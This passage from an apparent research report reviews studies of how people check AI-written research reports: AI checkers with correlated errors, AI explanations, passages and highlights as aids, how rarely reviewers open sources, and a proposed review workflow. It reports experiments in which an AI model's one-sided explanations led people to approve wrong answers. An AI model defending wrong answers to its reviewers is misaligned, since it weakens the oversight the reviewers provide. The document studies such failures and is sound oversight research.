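The 83.4 percent may overstate DeepFact-Eval's accuracy. Two of the three checkers that disputed the specialists' verdicts were versions of it, so it helped shape the answers it was later scored against. FIRE and SAFE had no such role. On three older test sets, whose answers it had no part in, DeepFact-Eval agreed with 84.6, 82 and 55 percent of the answers. Many of those answers seem to have been wrong. In a sample of 30 claims from the third set on which the checker and the old answers disagreed, experts who did not know the source of each verdict sided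 with DeepFact-Eval on 28. In the first set, they sided with it on only four of the ten disagreements that they judged this way and could settle. Nobody reviewed the claims on which the checker and the old answers agreed, so any mistakes they shared went uncorrected.

### Errors that the writer and the checker share

A checker is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to those of whoever it is checking. In round 1, the specialist and the checker were both wrong on 16 known-answer claims, compared with about 15 expected if their mistakes were unrelated. The correlation between their errors was 0.02, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that both were wrong on exactly the same claims. This helps explain why the disputes were so productive.

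Two AI models usually have more in common. Shi and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.60 between the errors of a Claude model and a Gemini model, compared with 0.41 between people and a model. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39. The number of independent judges that $k$ such judges are worth is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar{\varphi}}$$

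where $\bar{\varphi}$ is the average correlation. For the nine judges this comes to 2.2. All nine were wrong together on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent judges would have done that less than once. A unanimous panel of AI checkers is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks.

Using a checker from a different company helps somewhat, but the two models can still make the same mistakes. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found that models tend to favor answers that resemble their own reasoning, and that a model from another family is often a more useful checker than the same model or a closely related one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection, that gave the same wrong answer to nearly every question they both got wrong. More accurate models also shared more of their errors,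 so the problem may persist as models improve.

The known-answer claims in DeepFact can't measure this risk. The researchers inserted the errors after AI systems had written the reports, so an AI checker was not especially likely to share them. A related checker may well repeat a mistake that a model makes by itself because of something it learned or how it reads a certain kind of paper. The reports that OpenAI's models checked in the study included some by OpenAI's own research system, but Huang and colleagues don't break the results down by which system wrote the report.

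The writer and the checker can also share a source. DeepFact-Eval, the checker that passed the false claim about special models for grading long texts, had relied on the same paper as the report. A checker from another company would have made the same mistake if it had consulted only that paper.

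## Passages or explanations beside each claim

DeepFact's specialists saw an AI checker's evidence and reasoning together, so that study can't show which helped. Other experiments have tested them separately. Some put a passage copied from the source beside each claim, while others put an AI-written explanation of why the claim is or isn't correct. Explanations save more time than passages, but people who rely on explanations approve more wrong claims.

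### The CSIRO experiment

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency CSIRO, had 162 people in the United States check answers that an AI model had extracted from three articles about endangered animals. The five answers for each article covered the study's location, the digital technology it used, the threats to the animal, the findings and the recommendations. The model's original answers were all correct, so the researchers also had it write plausible wrong ones. About 30 percent of the answers people saw were wrong. For an article on the capercaillie, a large grouse, the correct location was Scotland and the wrong one was Alberta, Canada.

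The researchers randomly assigned 54 people to each of three kinds of help. Only one group could open and search the full article. Another saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and the third saw an AI-written explanation.

| Help | Seconds per answer | Judgments correct | Answers accepted | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 85.7% | 71.5% | 91% | 26% |
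| Three passages | 33.0 | 83.1% | 64.7% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 80.8% | 86.5% | 98% | 60% |

The last two columns are calculated from the two before them. If people accept a share $A$ of the answers, judge a share $C$ correctly, and a share $w$ of the answers are wrong, then

$$\text{share of wrong answers accepted} = \frac{A - C + w}{2w}$$

The table assumes that $w$ was exactly 0.3 in every group.

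Passages cut the time per answer by 28 percent and explanations by 45 percent. The differences in overall accuracy were small enough to be due to chance, but people with explanations were significantly worse at catching wrong answers than either of the other groups. They made up for most of those errors by accepting nearly every right answer. They felt just as sure of their judgments as the other groups did.

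The explanations also increased people's trust in the AI that had written the answers. People who saw explanations rated the AI 5.4 out of 7 for trust, compared with 4.1 in the group with the article and 4.3 in the group with passages. But they rated the explanations themselves about as trustworthy as the other groups rated the passages and the article.

The three groups were about equally accurate on short answers, such as a location, but on lists and summaries, people with the article did significantly better than people with explanations. They also did somewhat better than people with passages, though that gap could be due to chance. One wrong summary of the capercaillie article's recommendations mentioned feeding stations on the Cairngorms estates, which is close to what the article recommended, but added limits on hunting permits and a public education campaign. A reader can't reject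 those additions from three paragraphs alone, because the rest of the article might recommend them.

Irons and colleagues call this analysis exploratory. Still, most sentences in an AI research report are more like the summaries than the locations.

### What the explaining model was told to do

The researchers gave the explaining model the article and the answer, and told it to "justify why this answer is appropriate", even when the answer was wrong. Sometimes the model instead explained why a wrong answer was wrong. The researchers kept those explanations but don't report how many there were. Participants had read that "a different AI" would check the answer and explain whether it was correct, but the model that wrote the explanations had also extracted the answers. Participants therefore had good reason to expect an independent assessment, but often got an explanation that argued only in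 the answer's favor.

This probably accounts for much of the gap. If people followed every explanation, the model must have defended about 60 percent of the wrong answers and objected to the rest. If a checker trying to be right had objected to 80 percent of them, the same people would have accepted only 20 percent, about as many as they did with passages. At the other extreme, if the model defended every wrong answer, people rejected about 40 percent of its defenses. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how people respond when an explanation supports a wrong answer than of how often an ordinary checker would mislead them.

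Jain and colleagues ran a fairer comparison, using an AI assistant trained to find out whether a sentence was accurate, not to defend it. They tested ten versions of its help, varying whether people saw its search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence. On the sentences the AI was least sure about, search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. People relied too much on the AI when versions added its verdict and confidence, so an AI can apparently mislead people even when it hasn't been told to argue for one side.

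### An earlier experiment with ChatGPT

The best-known experiment on this question is *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-3.5, a model that newer ones have long since surpassed. Eighty people each judged 20 claims, half of them true. The claims came from a game in which players write statements based on Wikipedia to fool other players.

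Sixteen people judged the claims without help. Four other groups of 16 got either ten Wikipedia paragraphs, a ChatGPT explanation, both of these, or a pair of explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false. To produce the single explanation, the researchers gave ChatGPT the same ten paragraphs and asked whether the claim was true. Its verdict was right for 78 percent of the claims.

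| Help | All claims | Claims ChatGPT got right | Claims ChatGPT got wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | not given |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |
| Explanations for both sides | about 69% | 73% | 56% | not given |
| Passages and explanation | about 77% | 87% | 43% | 2.7 |

(The two approximate figures are calculated from the columns beside them, using the 78 percent.)

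People judged claims about as accurately with explanations as with passages, and took only 40 percent as long. But when the explanation was wrong, they were right only 35 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing or having no help. They spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones, so they apparently didn't notice anything amiss. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages. Others said they knew nothing about the subject and trusted ChatGPT.

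When people rejected a wrong explanation, it was most often because they noticed that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT called false the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes, a US chief justice, died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, then stated that he died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and was buried in the Bronx. Readers could catch that error by reading closely, but they couldn't catch a wrong explanation that was consistent this way, and newer models probably contradict themselves less often.

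Showing people arguments for and against each claim reduced over-reliance. Accuracy rose from 35 to 56 percent on claims that ChatGPT had got wrong, but fell from 87 to 73 percent on claims it had got right, because people now had to choose between two arguments and the wrong one could be just as fluent. One false claim credited the baseball manager Joe Torre with the third-most wins of all time. The argument for the claim only repeated that he ranked third, and the argument against it gave his correct rank, fifth. Readers could not tell from the two arguments which rank was right, though a list of managers by wins would have shown the correct rank immediately. Overall, people who saw both arguments did no better than people who read passages.

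People judged 43 percent of the claims ChatGPT got wrong accurately when they saw passages with the explanation, compared with 35 percent when they saw the explanation alone. The paper's introduction describes the drop in over-reliance as significant, but this difference could be due to chance. People spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so they probably did read the passages.

### Why a bad explanation is hard to reject

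A passage only saves the reviewer from searching for the relevant text, while an explanation also does the interpreting and deciding for them. Irons and colleagues link this difference to older research on automation. People usually do better when a machine gathers information for them, but when it also recommends a decision, they tend to lose track of the details that would let them notice a mistake.

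In the housing example, an explanation might read: "The pilot evaluation found a 12 percent reduction in gas use, so the claim is supported." A reader may find little to object to in that sentence. But the passage itself mentions only the participating homes and one winter, so someone who reads it may wonder how other homes did.

People seem to value seeing the evidence for a claim. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people decide whether to use an AI system's verdict on a claim or call for more research. Participants could always open two source documents with one click. They named the documents as the most useful information whether or not the AI was right, but used them less when they also had an explanation. Those who trusted the AI less relied on the documents more.

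Time may also matter. In a trial run without a time limit, people often concentrated on the documents and ignored the AI's output. The researchers wanted to study how people use that output, so in the final experiment they gave people five minutes per claim and asked whether to use the AI's verdict, instead of whether the claim was true. A reviewer with forty reports to check works under conditions more like those of the final experiment.

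### Links and highlights

Links and highlights show where part of a text came from without giving a verdict. Two experiments with older models suggest that these aids make checking faster but don't help people find more errors.

*Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references* (Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues, 2023) introduces SymGen, a method for linking text to a table of data. When the model summarizes a basketball game, it writes a reference to a cell in the statistics table instead of a number, and a program then fills in the value. Readers can hover over the number to see which cell it came from. The references were over 99 percent accurate, far more accurate than the citations in most AI research reports.

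Sixty people each checked four summaries, two with links and two without. About half of the summaries contained one planted error, a reference changed to point to a different cell with a similar value. In a practice example, the text credited Stephen Curry with 38 points when he had scored 37. Hovering over the 38 showed that it was his team's three-point shooting percentage.

With links, people took 1.98 minutes per summary instead of 2.50 and felt slightly more confident. They were no better at finding errors, even though the links could expose those errors. The paper gives one accuracy figure for each version, combining correct and incorrect summaries. Each version had only about 60 faulty summaries, so the study could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points in either direction.

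*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) did separate them. Its method, Highlighted Chain of Thought, has a model restate the question with its key facts highlighted, then highlight the same facts in its answer. Sixty-three students each checked ten answers to math problems or questions about a short text, with at most two minutes per answer. Half of the answers in the pool were wrong.

| Version | Seconds per answer | Accuracy on correct answers | Accuracy on incorrect answers |
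|---|---|---|---|
| Without highlights | 62.4 | 79% | 72% |
| With highlights | 47.3 | 84% | 55% |

Students with highlights worked about a quarter faster and recognized more of the correct answers, but they approved 45 percent of the incorrect ones, compared with 28 percent for students without highlights. The scoring may exaggerate that difference. When a student ran out of time, the researchers recorded a verdict of "incorrect", which earned credit if the answer was wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often and got more of this credit.

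Two of the mistakes show how highlights can mislead. One question asked how many field goals a football player kicked in the fourth quarter. The text described three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". Anyone who read the whole text could have found the third. In the second mistake, the highlighted facts were correct, but the model multiplied 17 by 241 and got 4,100 instead of 4,097. Highlights can show where the 17 and the 241 came from, but not whether the multiplication is right.

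Nguyen and colleagues expect highlights to improve accuracy overall, because most answers from a good model are correct. If $M$ is the share of answers that are correct, and $H_c$ and $H_i$ are people's accuracy on correct and incorrect answers, their overall accuracy is

$$P = M H_c + (1 - M) H_i$$

On their figures, highlights raise overall accuracy once more than about 75 percent of the answers are correct. By the same formula, explanations overtake passages in the CSIRO experiment at about 74 percent. Good models now exceed both thresholds on many tasks. But a reviewer checks a report mainly to find wrong statements, and people with explanations or highlights would miss more of those at any level of $M$.

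### What a machine-chosen passage can leave out

Passages also have a weakness, because a program has to choose them. The CSIRO program ranked paragraphs by the words they shared with the answer, which tends to find the text most like the claim but not always the text a reviewer needs.

A system by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, includes a simple version of such a score. For a claim $c$ and a sentence $s$ in a source, it is

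$$\text{overlap}(c, s) = \frac{\text{words that } c \text{ and } s \text{ share}}{\text{words in } c}$$

The thermostat claim, "Smart thermostats cut household gas use by 12 percent", has nine words. Suppose the pilot evaluation states that "gas use in the participating homes fell by 12 percent over the first winter". That sentence shares five of the nine words, so it scores 0.56. If the evaluation also states that "no homes without the devices took part", that sentence scores 0, although it matters more for judging the claim. Xu and colleagues' system also keeps sentences with a similar meaning, which helps when the source uses different words, but a sentence about how a study was set up may still not resemble a claim about its result.

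Longer extracts don't fully solve this. Si and colleagues gave people ten paragraphs averaging 188 words, but for 18.5 percent of the claims these still lacked some of the evidence needed. Both people and ChatGPT were less accurate on those claims. One false claim was that the Bee Gees toured eleven times. A participant had both the passages and ChatGPT's correct explanation that the evidence didn't support the claim. The participant found only a couple of tours in the text but still called the claim true. Longer extracts also take more time to read. Ten such paragraphs contain nearly 1,900 words, so people who spent two and a half minutes on them must have been skimming.

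A missing passage can also make people too strict. In the CSIRO experiment, people with passages rejected about 16 percent of the right answers. Irons and colleagues suggest that people preferred to say no when the three paragraphs didn't settle the question. Wrongly rejecting a claim is usually the safer mistake for a reviewer, who can correct it by opening the full source.

An extract may also appear without its source. Warren and colleagues hid who had published their documents, and participants still tried to guess how reliable the sources were. A reviewer who saw only the sentence from page 31 would not know that thermostat manufacturers had published it. A useful passage therefore comes with its publisher, its date and a link to the page it came from.

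A map of the sources can show what a report omits, which passages chosen for each claim can't. Xu and colleagues had 18 people check summaries of 60 documents in three layouts, all with evidence linked to each claim. On average, people got 6.3 of ten tasks right when the documents were in a plain list, and 8.6 when the screen grouped them by topic or arranged them by the part of the summary they related to. The gains were largest in identifying which topics the documents covered and how many documents discussed each. In one demonstration, the map showed that a summary had largely ignored a group of 26 science articles.

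The maps did little to help people find contradicted or unsupported claims, probably because all three layouts already showed an AI judge's label for each claim. A map also covers only the documents that someone has collected. If the housing office's system never found a study of loft insulation, no arrangement of its sources would show that the study was missing.

### Time and errors over a whole report

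The CSIRO figures give a rough idea of how each kind of help would affect the checking of a report with 87 statements, nine of which are wrong.

| Help | Time for a first pass | Wrong statements approved, of 9 | Right statements rejected, of 78 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 66 minutes | 2.4 | 7 |
| Three passages | 48 minutes | 1.7 | 12 |
| AI explanation | 37 minutes | 5.4 | 1.5 |

A reviewer using explanations finishes the first pass 11 minutes sooner than one using passages but misses almost four more errors. The reviewer using passages would also reject more statements, counting both correct and incorrect ones: about 20, compared with about five. If looking up each rejected statement in full takes five minutes, the whole check takes about two and a half hours with passages and one hour with explanations. Each additional error caught with passages therefore takes nearly 25 more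 minutes. That is worth the time for claims that support a report's conclusions, but perhaps not for background details.

The times are probably too low for real reports, because the CSIRO articles were short and written for the public, people already knew which article to check, and the averages include only correct judgments. The explanations were also unusually one-sided, so a better checker would narrow the gap in errors. The researchers excluded responses where people appeared not to have used the help, so the figures apply to reviewers who open the evidence.

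## Whether reviewers check when they can

Showing evidence beside a claim helps only if the reviewer looks at it and acts on it. In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), 26 scientists and engineers at NASA edited AI-written text about research papers, once with ordinary citations and once with a display that matched each claim to its evidence. The display lowered their trust in the AI, but they changed no more of its text than they did with ordinary citations.

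### What the display showed

The participants worked from four papers on exploring or settling Mars, which none of them knew well. In one task, they edited a draft of about 300 words that compared the papers. In the other, they edited a similar draft that defended one of the papers against likely criticism, as if they had written that paper. The researchers suggested about 20 minutes per task. Each participant used one display for the first task and the other for the second, in random order.

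The screen showed the draft on the left, evidence on the right, and a chatbot between them that answered questions about the papers. In the version with ordinary citations, clicking a highlighted sentence in the chatbot's answer showed the matching source text word for word.

PaperTrail needed more preparation. Before the study, an AI model listed the checkable claims in the papers, and a program attached the sentences most similar to each claim as evidence. When a participant asked a question, a model split the chatbot's answer into claims. The system then selected the relevant claims from the papers and matched them with those in the answer. Teal cards showed the papers' claims that the answer included, red cards showed those it left out, and a bar showed how much of the relevant material it covered. If the housing office had asked about the pilot evaluation, a red card might have shown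 that the pilot had no comparison group.

### Less trust, but no more editing

| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI model, out of 7 | 4.22 | 3.68 | 0.015 |
| Reliance on the draft, from 0 to 1 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.313 |
| Confidence in the edited text, out of 7 | 4.27 | 4.05 | 0.525 |
| Ease of use | 5.05 | 4.48 | 0.026 |
| Clicks on the evidence features | 8.3 | 12.5 | 0.137 |
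| Questions to the chatbot | 3.7 | 4.1 | 0.438 |

Only the differences in trust and ease of use are statistically significant. The paper calls the difference in clicks "marginally significant", but a p-value of 0.137 doesn't support that.

Over half of the participants blamed a lack of time. One wrote that the deadline had made them depend on the AI more and spend less time checking its output. PaperTrail made the time shortage worse by taking about 90 seconds to answer a new question, though it answered prepared questions immediately. Participants also found the screen cluttered. One, on a small laptop, could read only a line or two at a time in some windows.

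Some participants didn't think the task called for much checking. One had read none of the papers and didn't believe everything the AI told them, but "figured it was close enough" for the task. The participants were unpaid volunteers, and nobody was going to use the text. A reviewer whose employer will act on a report has more reason to check it.

In another respect, the study may understate the problem, because it left out some of the people who checked least. The researchers excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished. Some of the 12 had rushed through both tasks without using the evidence features, and others had given up on the features because of the delay. Excluding them makes sense in a test of the display.

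### Whether edit distance measures checking

The reliance score compares the AI's draft with the text that the participant handed in. A program first removes common words such as "the" and reduces the others to their basic forms. It then counts the fewest words that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn the draft $x$ into the final text $y$. This count is the edit distance, $d(x, y)$, and the score is

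$$R = 1 - \frac{d(x, y)}{\max(|x|, |y|)}$$

where $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the lengths of the two texts in words. A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing.

Suppose a draft has 180 words left after the program removes the common ones. A reviewer who traces the thermostat figure, finds the later trial and changes "12" to "3" has replaced one word, for a score of 0.994. A second reviewer checks every sentence, finds them all correct and scores 1. A third opens no sources but replaces 45 words to improve the style, and scores 0.75, which counts as relying on the AI least.

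Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much people edited, but not the quality of the edits or the finished texts. They note that people may have left text alone because they expected PaperTrail to warn them of problems. One participant made no edits but asked the chatbot questions to check that its responses were accurate.

The display also attached its evidence to the chatbot's answers, not to the draft, so a participant who saw a red card still had to work out whether the draft had the same gap. The cards could also be wrong, and people couldn't easily tell whether the AI had made a real error or the system had failed to find the claim in the papers.

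The sample was also small, and the spread of the scores suggests the study could have missed a real drop in reliance of about 0.1. So the result is good evidence that doubt doesn't automatically lead to much more editing, but it doesn't show how much people checked. A better test would plant errors in the draft, count how many were corrected, and record which sources people opened.

### How often people open a source

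People report checking AI answers more often than their clicks suggest. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 947 said they checked some answers but not all, 39 said they never checked, and 14 said they always did. The most common methods were searching online and looking at the sources the AI provided.

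In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (Ouyang and Narechania, 2026), 12 undergraduates were asked to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. They clicked on ChatGPT's references the most, at a rate of only about 12 percent. They were still mostly satisfied with the answers. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that ordinary Google users clicked on a source cited in an AI summary on only 1 percent of visits to pages that had one. Most of those users probably didn't intend to check anything. Answers may matter more at work, but *AI Adoption Across a Multinational Workforce* (2026) found that 52 percent of people surveyed about a human resources tool never or rarely clicked on its sources.

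Averages like these can hide sharp differences between people. In *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, while a browser extension recorded the other pages they visited. Of these people, 82 consulted a source other than AI on every question, and 63 never did. Whether they checked depended more on what they already thought of chatbots than on the chatbot's answer. An organization whose reviewers open half of the cited sources on average may therefore have some who open nearly all of them and others who open almost none, and it would have to look at each reviewer's record to find out.

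People who opened other pages to consult a second AI system tended to answer more accurately, but those who opened them to search the web did not.

Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight people under 30. One said they would click on a source, but probably not if they were in a rush. The same person took a high-confidence label to mean that the AI had already double-checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that". A label meant to help people decide what to check can therefore lead some of them not to check.

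The experiment in the same study was much larger, with 5,151 people, but it can't show whether source labels lead to more checking. Each person saw a screenshot of one answer and had no link to open. They looked at it for at least 30 seconds, and rated wrong answers 3.63 out of 5 for accuracy, compared with 3.78 for right ones. One of the wrong answers gave the starting dose of a blood pressure drug as 500 milligrams instead of 100. Different labels for sources and confidence changed people's first impressions only slightly. (Four of the six authors did the work at Meta, which makes a chatbot.)

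### What makes a researcher start or stop checking

*Although Powerful, it's not Infallible* (Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha, City St George's, University of London, 2026) studied 16 academics as they used AI for research they had already planned. The participants thought aloud for half an hour and then answered questions. The researchers did not tell them beforehand that the study was about checking.

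Participants often started to check when an answer clashed with something they knew. Others became suspicious of a bold statement without a reference, or of a summary that didn't sound like the paper's authors. These are sensible reasons, but they depend on the reader noticing something odd. Participants checked parts of the summary when they knew the paper. They often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking, even though they were less able to spot errors in them.

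A successful check could also lead a reviewer to stop checking. One researcher had received inaccurate quotations before, so she looked up a quotation in the source paper. She found its two halves in separate sentences and did not check the next two quotations, although one correct quotation is only weak evidence that others are correct.

Checking a source took some skill. The same researcher searched a paper for "mind perception theory" and found nothing, then removed "theory" and found the passage. Others' searches failed because the AI had reworded the source or because they couldn't remember the exact phrase. One participant, who didn't want systematic reviews, rejected a paper because a search tool had mislabeled it as one. He would have needed to read further to discover the error.

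Six of the 16 participants put off checking until they needed the information for their own work, such as a thesis or a paper. This can save time because they don't have to check claims they never use. But Visani Scozzi and colleagues warn that the time to check "may never come", especially for new researchers. They didn't follow the participants afterward, so they don't know how many went back to check. Someone who plans to check while writing may run out of time before the deadline.

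### A month of checking facts with a chatbot

Reviewers who let AI do the checking might also become worse at it. The MIT Media Lab's *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* is the study most often cited for this. It recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain, of whom 67 passed the attention checks and completed all three sessions, held two weeks apart. In each session they judged four news headlines with pictures, half of them fake, then discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer. Afterward they judged new items alone.

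With the chatbot's help, their accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But on new items they judged alone afterward, they scored 15.3 points lower in the last session than in the first. Nearly all of the decline was on fake items.

MIT News' *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news* describes this as a decline "compared to before the study started", but both scores come from tests people took just after using the chatbot. The scores from the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, and those fell by 6.8 points over the month. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7, so there may have been no lasting loss.

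The study also had no group that did the same tasks without AI. People may have been more tired or bored by the third session, and the later items may have been harder. In Churina's study, people who had received AI verdicts later did about as well alone as the comparison group, which is evidence against a large loss of skill, at least after brief use.

The chatbot was also unusually reliable, because the researchers had first removed the six items it got wrong. Participants therefore had good reason to agree with it more as the weeks went by. Professional reviewers work with AI checkers that make mistakes, and they can open sources instead of judging a headline and a picture. So the experiment doesn't show that using an AI checker makes reviewers worse at their jobs. However, MIT News mentions a 2025 study in which doctors who had used AI became worse at detecting cancer without it, so professional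 training may not fully protect against this effect.

As a sensible precaution, reviewers can check some claims without AI, including some planted errors, so that their employer can see whether their detection rate is falling. The reviewers' own impressions won't be enough to show this. About a quarter of the MIT participants began as skeptics and came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them to spot false news.

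### Making the check harder to skip

No published experiment appears to have tested a complete checking routine on people reviewing AI research reports against a deadline. Other work supports some parts of such a routine, but the rest are only inferred from how people fail to check.

Requiring reviewers to take a small checking step has the most support. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to think about a decision before accepting it. They also warn that people dislike such steps and find ways around them when the steps take too much effort. PaperTrail's participants could apparently hand in the draft without opening any cards, so the study did not test compulsory checking.

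The required step also has to involve the source. In *The Decision to Verify*, people had to wait ten seconds on each question and then state which answer the chatbot had chosen. This ensured that they had seen the answer, but 63 of them still consulted only AI. Reviewers of a report could instead be required to open the cited document and find the passage, though this is untested on long reports.

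Writing down the passage would make the step harder to fake. For the thermostat claim, the record might read "Page 31: gas use in the participating homes fell by 12 percent over the first winter. No comparison group." A reviewer who has found the passage can copy it in a few seconds, and a colleague can confirm it by searching for the words. A ticked box marked "source checked" is much weaker evidence, because someone can tick it after looking only at the title. The value of such a record is an inference, since none of these studies compared reviewers who kept one with reviewers who didn't.

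A fixed moment for checking is also untested, but it would address postponement. Checking each claim before copying it into a memo, slide or email is a better rule than checking before the report is finished, when time is shortest. The reviewer still avoids checking claims that nobody uses, and no longer has to remember to come back later.

The last measure is to reject any claim that has no recorded passage behind it. FactReview's fixed rules for approving claims let fewer faulty ones through than a language model's judgment did, but that was a test of software, so it is an inference that rejecting by default would also help human reviewers. Suppose a reviewer runs out of time after checking 40 of the 87 statements in an average Gemini report, and nine wrong statements are spread evenly through it. Accepting the unchecked statements would let about five wrong ones through. Rejecting them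 would keep those five out but also remove about 42 correct statements. If that would remove too much, the reviewer can keep the background details and mark them as unchecked, but should still leave out any unchecked claim on which a decision depends.

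## A review workflow for a growing number of reports

A reviewer who can't check every claim has to decide which ones to check and which habit to use on each. The habits differ in which errors they catch, how long they take and how well researchers have tested them.

| Habit | Errors it catches | Errors it misses | Time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close reading | Contradictions, wrong sums, conclusions that outrun the evidence shown | False claims that fit the rest of the text | Seconds per claim in a quick read | Three trials with planted errors, in which reviewers found 25 to 34 percent; none used AI reports |
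| Checking that references exist | Invented or garbled references | Real sources that don't support the claim | Perhaps 1 minute per reference, or 7 if the first search fails | Well-documented failures at consultancies; no timed trials |
| Source tracing | Claims that go beyond the source or contradict it | Outdated or mistaken sources, evidence that the report leaves out | 46 seconds in a short article, perhaps 5 minutes in a long one | One experiment on short articles; audits in which many citations failed |
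| Lateral reading | Hidden sponsors, unreliable publishers | Errors in reputable sources | 51 seconds to about 3.5 minutes per publisher | 14 controlled studies of lessons, with varied results |
| Corroboration | False claims with a genuine citation, outdated findings | Errors that many pages copy from one source | 2.5 minutes with passages supplied, up to about 25 for a specialist | Mixed: searching helped with well-covered claims but raised belief in false news |
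| Settling disputes with an AI checker | Claims that the checker disputes | Errors that the reviewer and the checker share | About half as long as checking alone | One study, apparently of five specialists, with no comparison group |
| Reading an AI explanation | Errors that the AI notices | Errors that the explanation defends | 25 to 61 seconds | Two experiments that agree |
| Comparing the report with a list of expected content | Omissions | Topics that the list also leaves out | Minutes per report | Researchers have used it to grade AI systems, not to help reviewers |

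The quickest checks mostly catch errors that leading models now seldom make. Corroboration can catch more serious errors but takes the longest, so reviewers need the quick checks to decide where to use the slower ones.

### From the first reading to a verdict

This workflow is a proposal. Researchers have tested many of its parts separately, largely on scientific papers, websites and short answers, but nobody appears to have tested them together on AI research reports.

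Suppose the housing office's report contains 100 claims. Before opening it, the reviewer takes five minutes to list what a report on heating bills should cover. The list might include loft insulation, which the report never mentions. The reviewer writes the list first because reading a fluent report may make it harder to think of what is missing.

An AI checker is a poor substitute for this list. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) found that AI judges tended to miss omissions in clinical notes written by AI. The researchers tried five kinds of remedy, including rewording the instructions and letting the judge vote several times, but none made the judges good enough to check individual notes. People miss omissions too, but about as often as they miss factual errors. In a study by Biro and colleagues, which the paper cites, physicians reviewing patient messages drafted by AI caught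 about a quarter to a third of each.

The reviewer then reads the report closely once, for about ten minutes, and marks any contradictions and the claims on which the conclusion rests. To find those claims, the reviewer can ask whether the office would do something different if a claim were false. The 12 percent saving and the price of a thermostat pass this test, but the year the first smart thermostat went on sale does not. A report that makes one recommendation might typically have five marked claims.

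Software opens every link and looks up every reference. The reviewer then searches by hand for any references the software can't find. If several turn out to be invented, the reviewer can send the report back without checking it further.

The reviewer then traces the five marked claims to their sources, copies out each supporting passage and notes who published it. The reviewer also checks the most consequential claim against other sources. In the housing report, this check turns up the later trial, which found a 3 percent saving. The recommendation is then no longer justified, even if the other 99 claims are accurate.

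Finally, the reviewer numbers the 95 unmarked claims and traces ten that a computer picks at random. If all ten hold up, the report passes this stage. If two or more fail, the reviewer sends the whole report back. If exactly one fails, the reviewer checks ten more and rejects the report if any of those fail.

An AI checker can go over the remaining claims for between $20 and $120 per report, but its flags shouldn't replace the random sample. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated a similar choice in SNAP, the US food assistance program. In one version, staff reviewed only the cases AI flagged; in the other, they also put unflagged cases through ordinary review. When the AI was assumed to flag only some of the errors it could detect, 17 jurisdictions reached the target with flags alone, compared with 25 with both kinds of review. Even when it was assumed to flag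 every error it could detect, 21 reached the target with flags alone and 27 with both, because there were some types of error it couldn't detect.

### Hours for twenty reports

Checking every claim soon becomes impossible. People in the experiment by Si and colleagues took 2.53 minutes per claim when they had passages to read. At that speed, twenty reports of 100 claims each would take

$$20 \times 100 \times 2.53 = 5{,}060 \text{ minutes} \approx 84 \text{ hours}$$

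Checking ten claims per report would take 8.4 hours. The people timed for these estimates didn't have to find the passages themselves, so the real times are probably longer. At five minutes per claim, the total would be 167 hours, or 17 hours if only ten claims per report were checked.

The whole workflow falls between the two. The table keeps the 2.53 minutes for source tracing and allows 25 minutes to corroborate one claim. It also assumes that the software flags two references per report and that each takes seven minutes to look up.

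| Step | Minutes per report | Hours for twenty reports |
|---|---|---|
| List of expected content and close reading | 15 | 5.0 |
| Looking up flagged references | 14 | 4.7 |
| Tracing five marked claims | 13 | 4.2 |
| Corroborating one claim | 25 | 8.3 |
| Tracing ten random claims | 25 | 8.4 |
| Total | 92 | 31 |

Second samples of ten would add at most about three hours. If each claim took five minutes to trace, the 31 hours would become 43, still about a quarter of the 167 hours needed to trace every claim.

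In these hours, the reviewer is more likely to catch an error in a marked claim than in an unmarked one. Suppose they recognize 60 percent of the errors in the claims they check. They then have a 60 percent chance of finding an error in a marked claim. An error in an unmarked claim has about a 10 percent chance of being in the first sample, so they have only about a 6 percent chance of finding it. Most errors in background details will remain unless the report is sent back, and readers should know that nobody has checked those details individually.

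### What ten random claims can show

Let $p$ be the share of claims that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong claims that the reviewer recognizes when checking them, and $n$ the number of claims in the sample. The chance of finding at least one error is about

$$P = 1 - (1 - pd)^n$$

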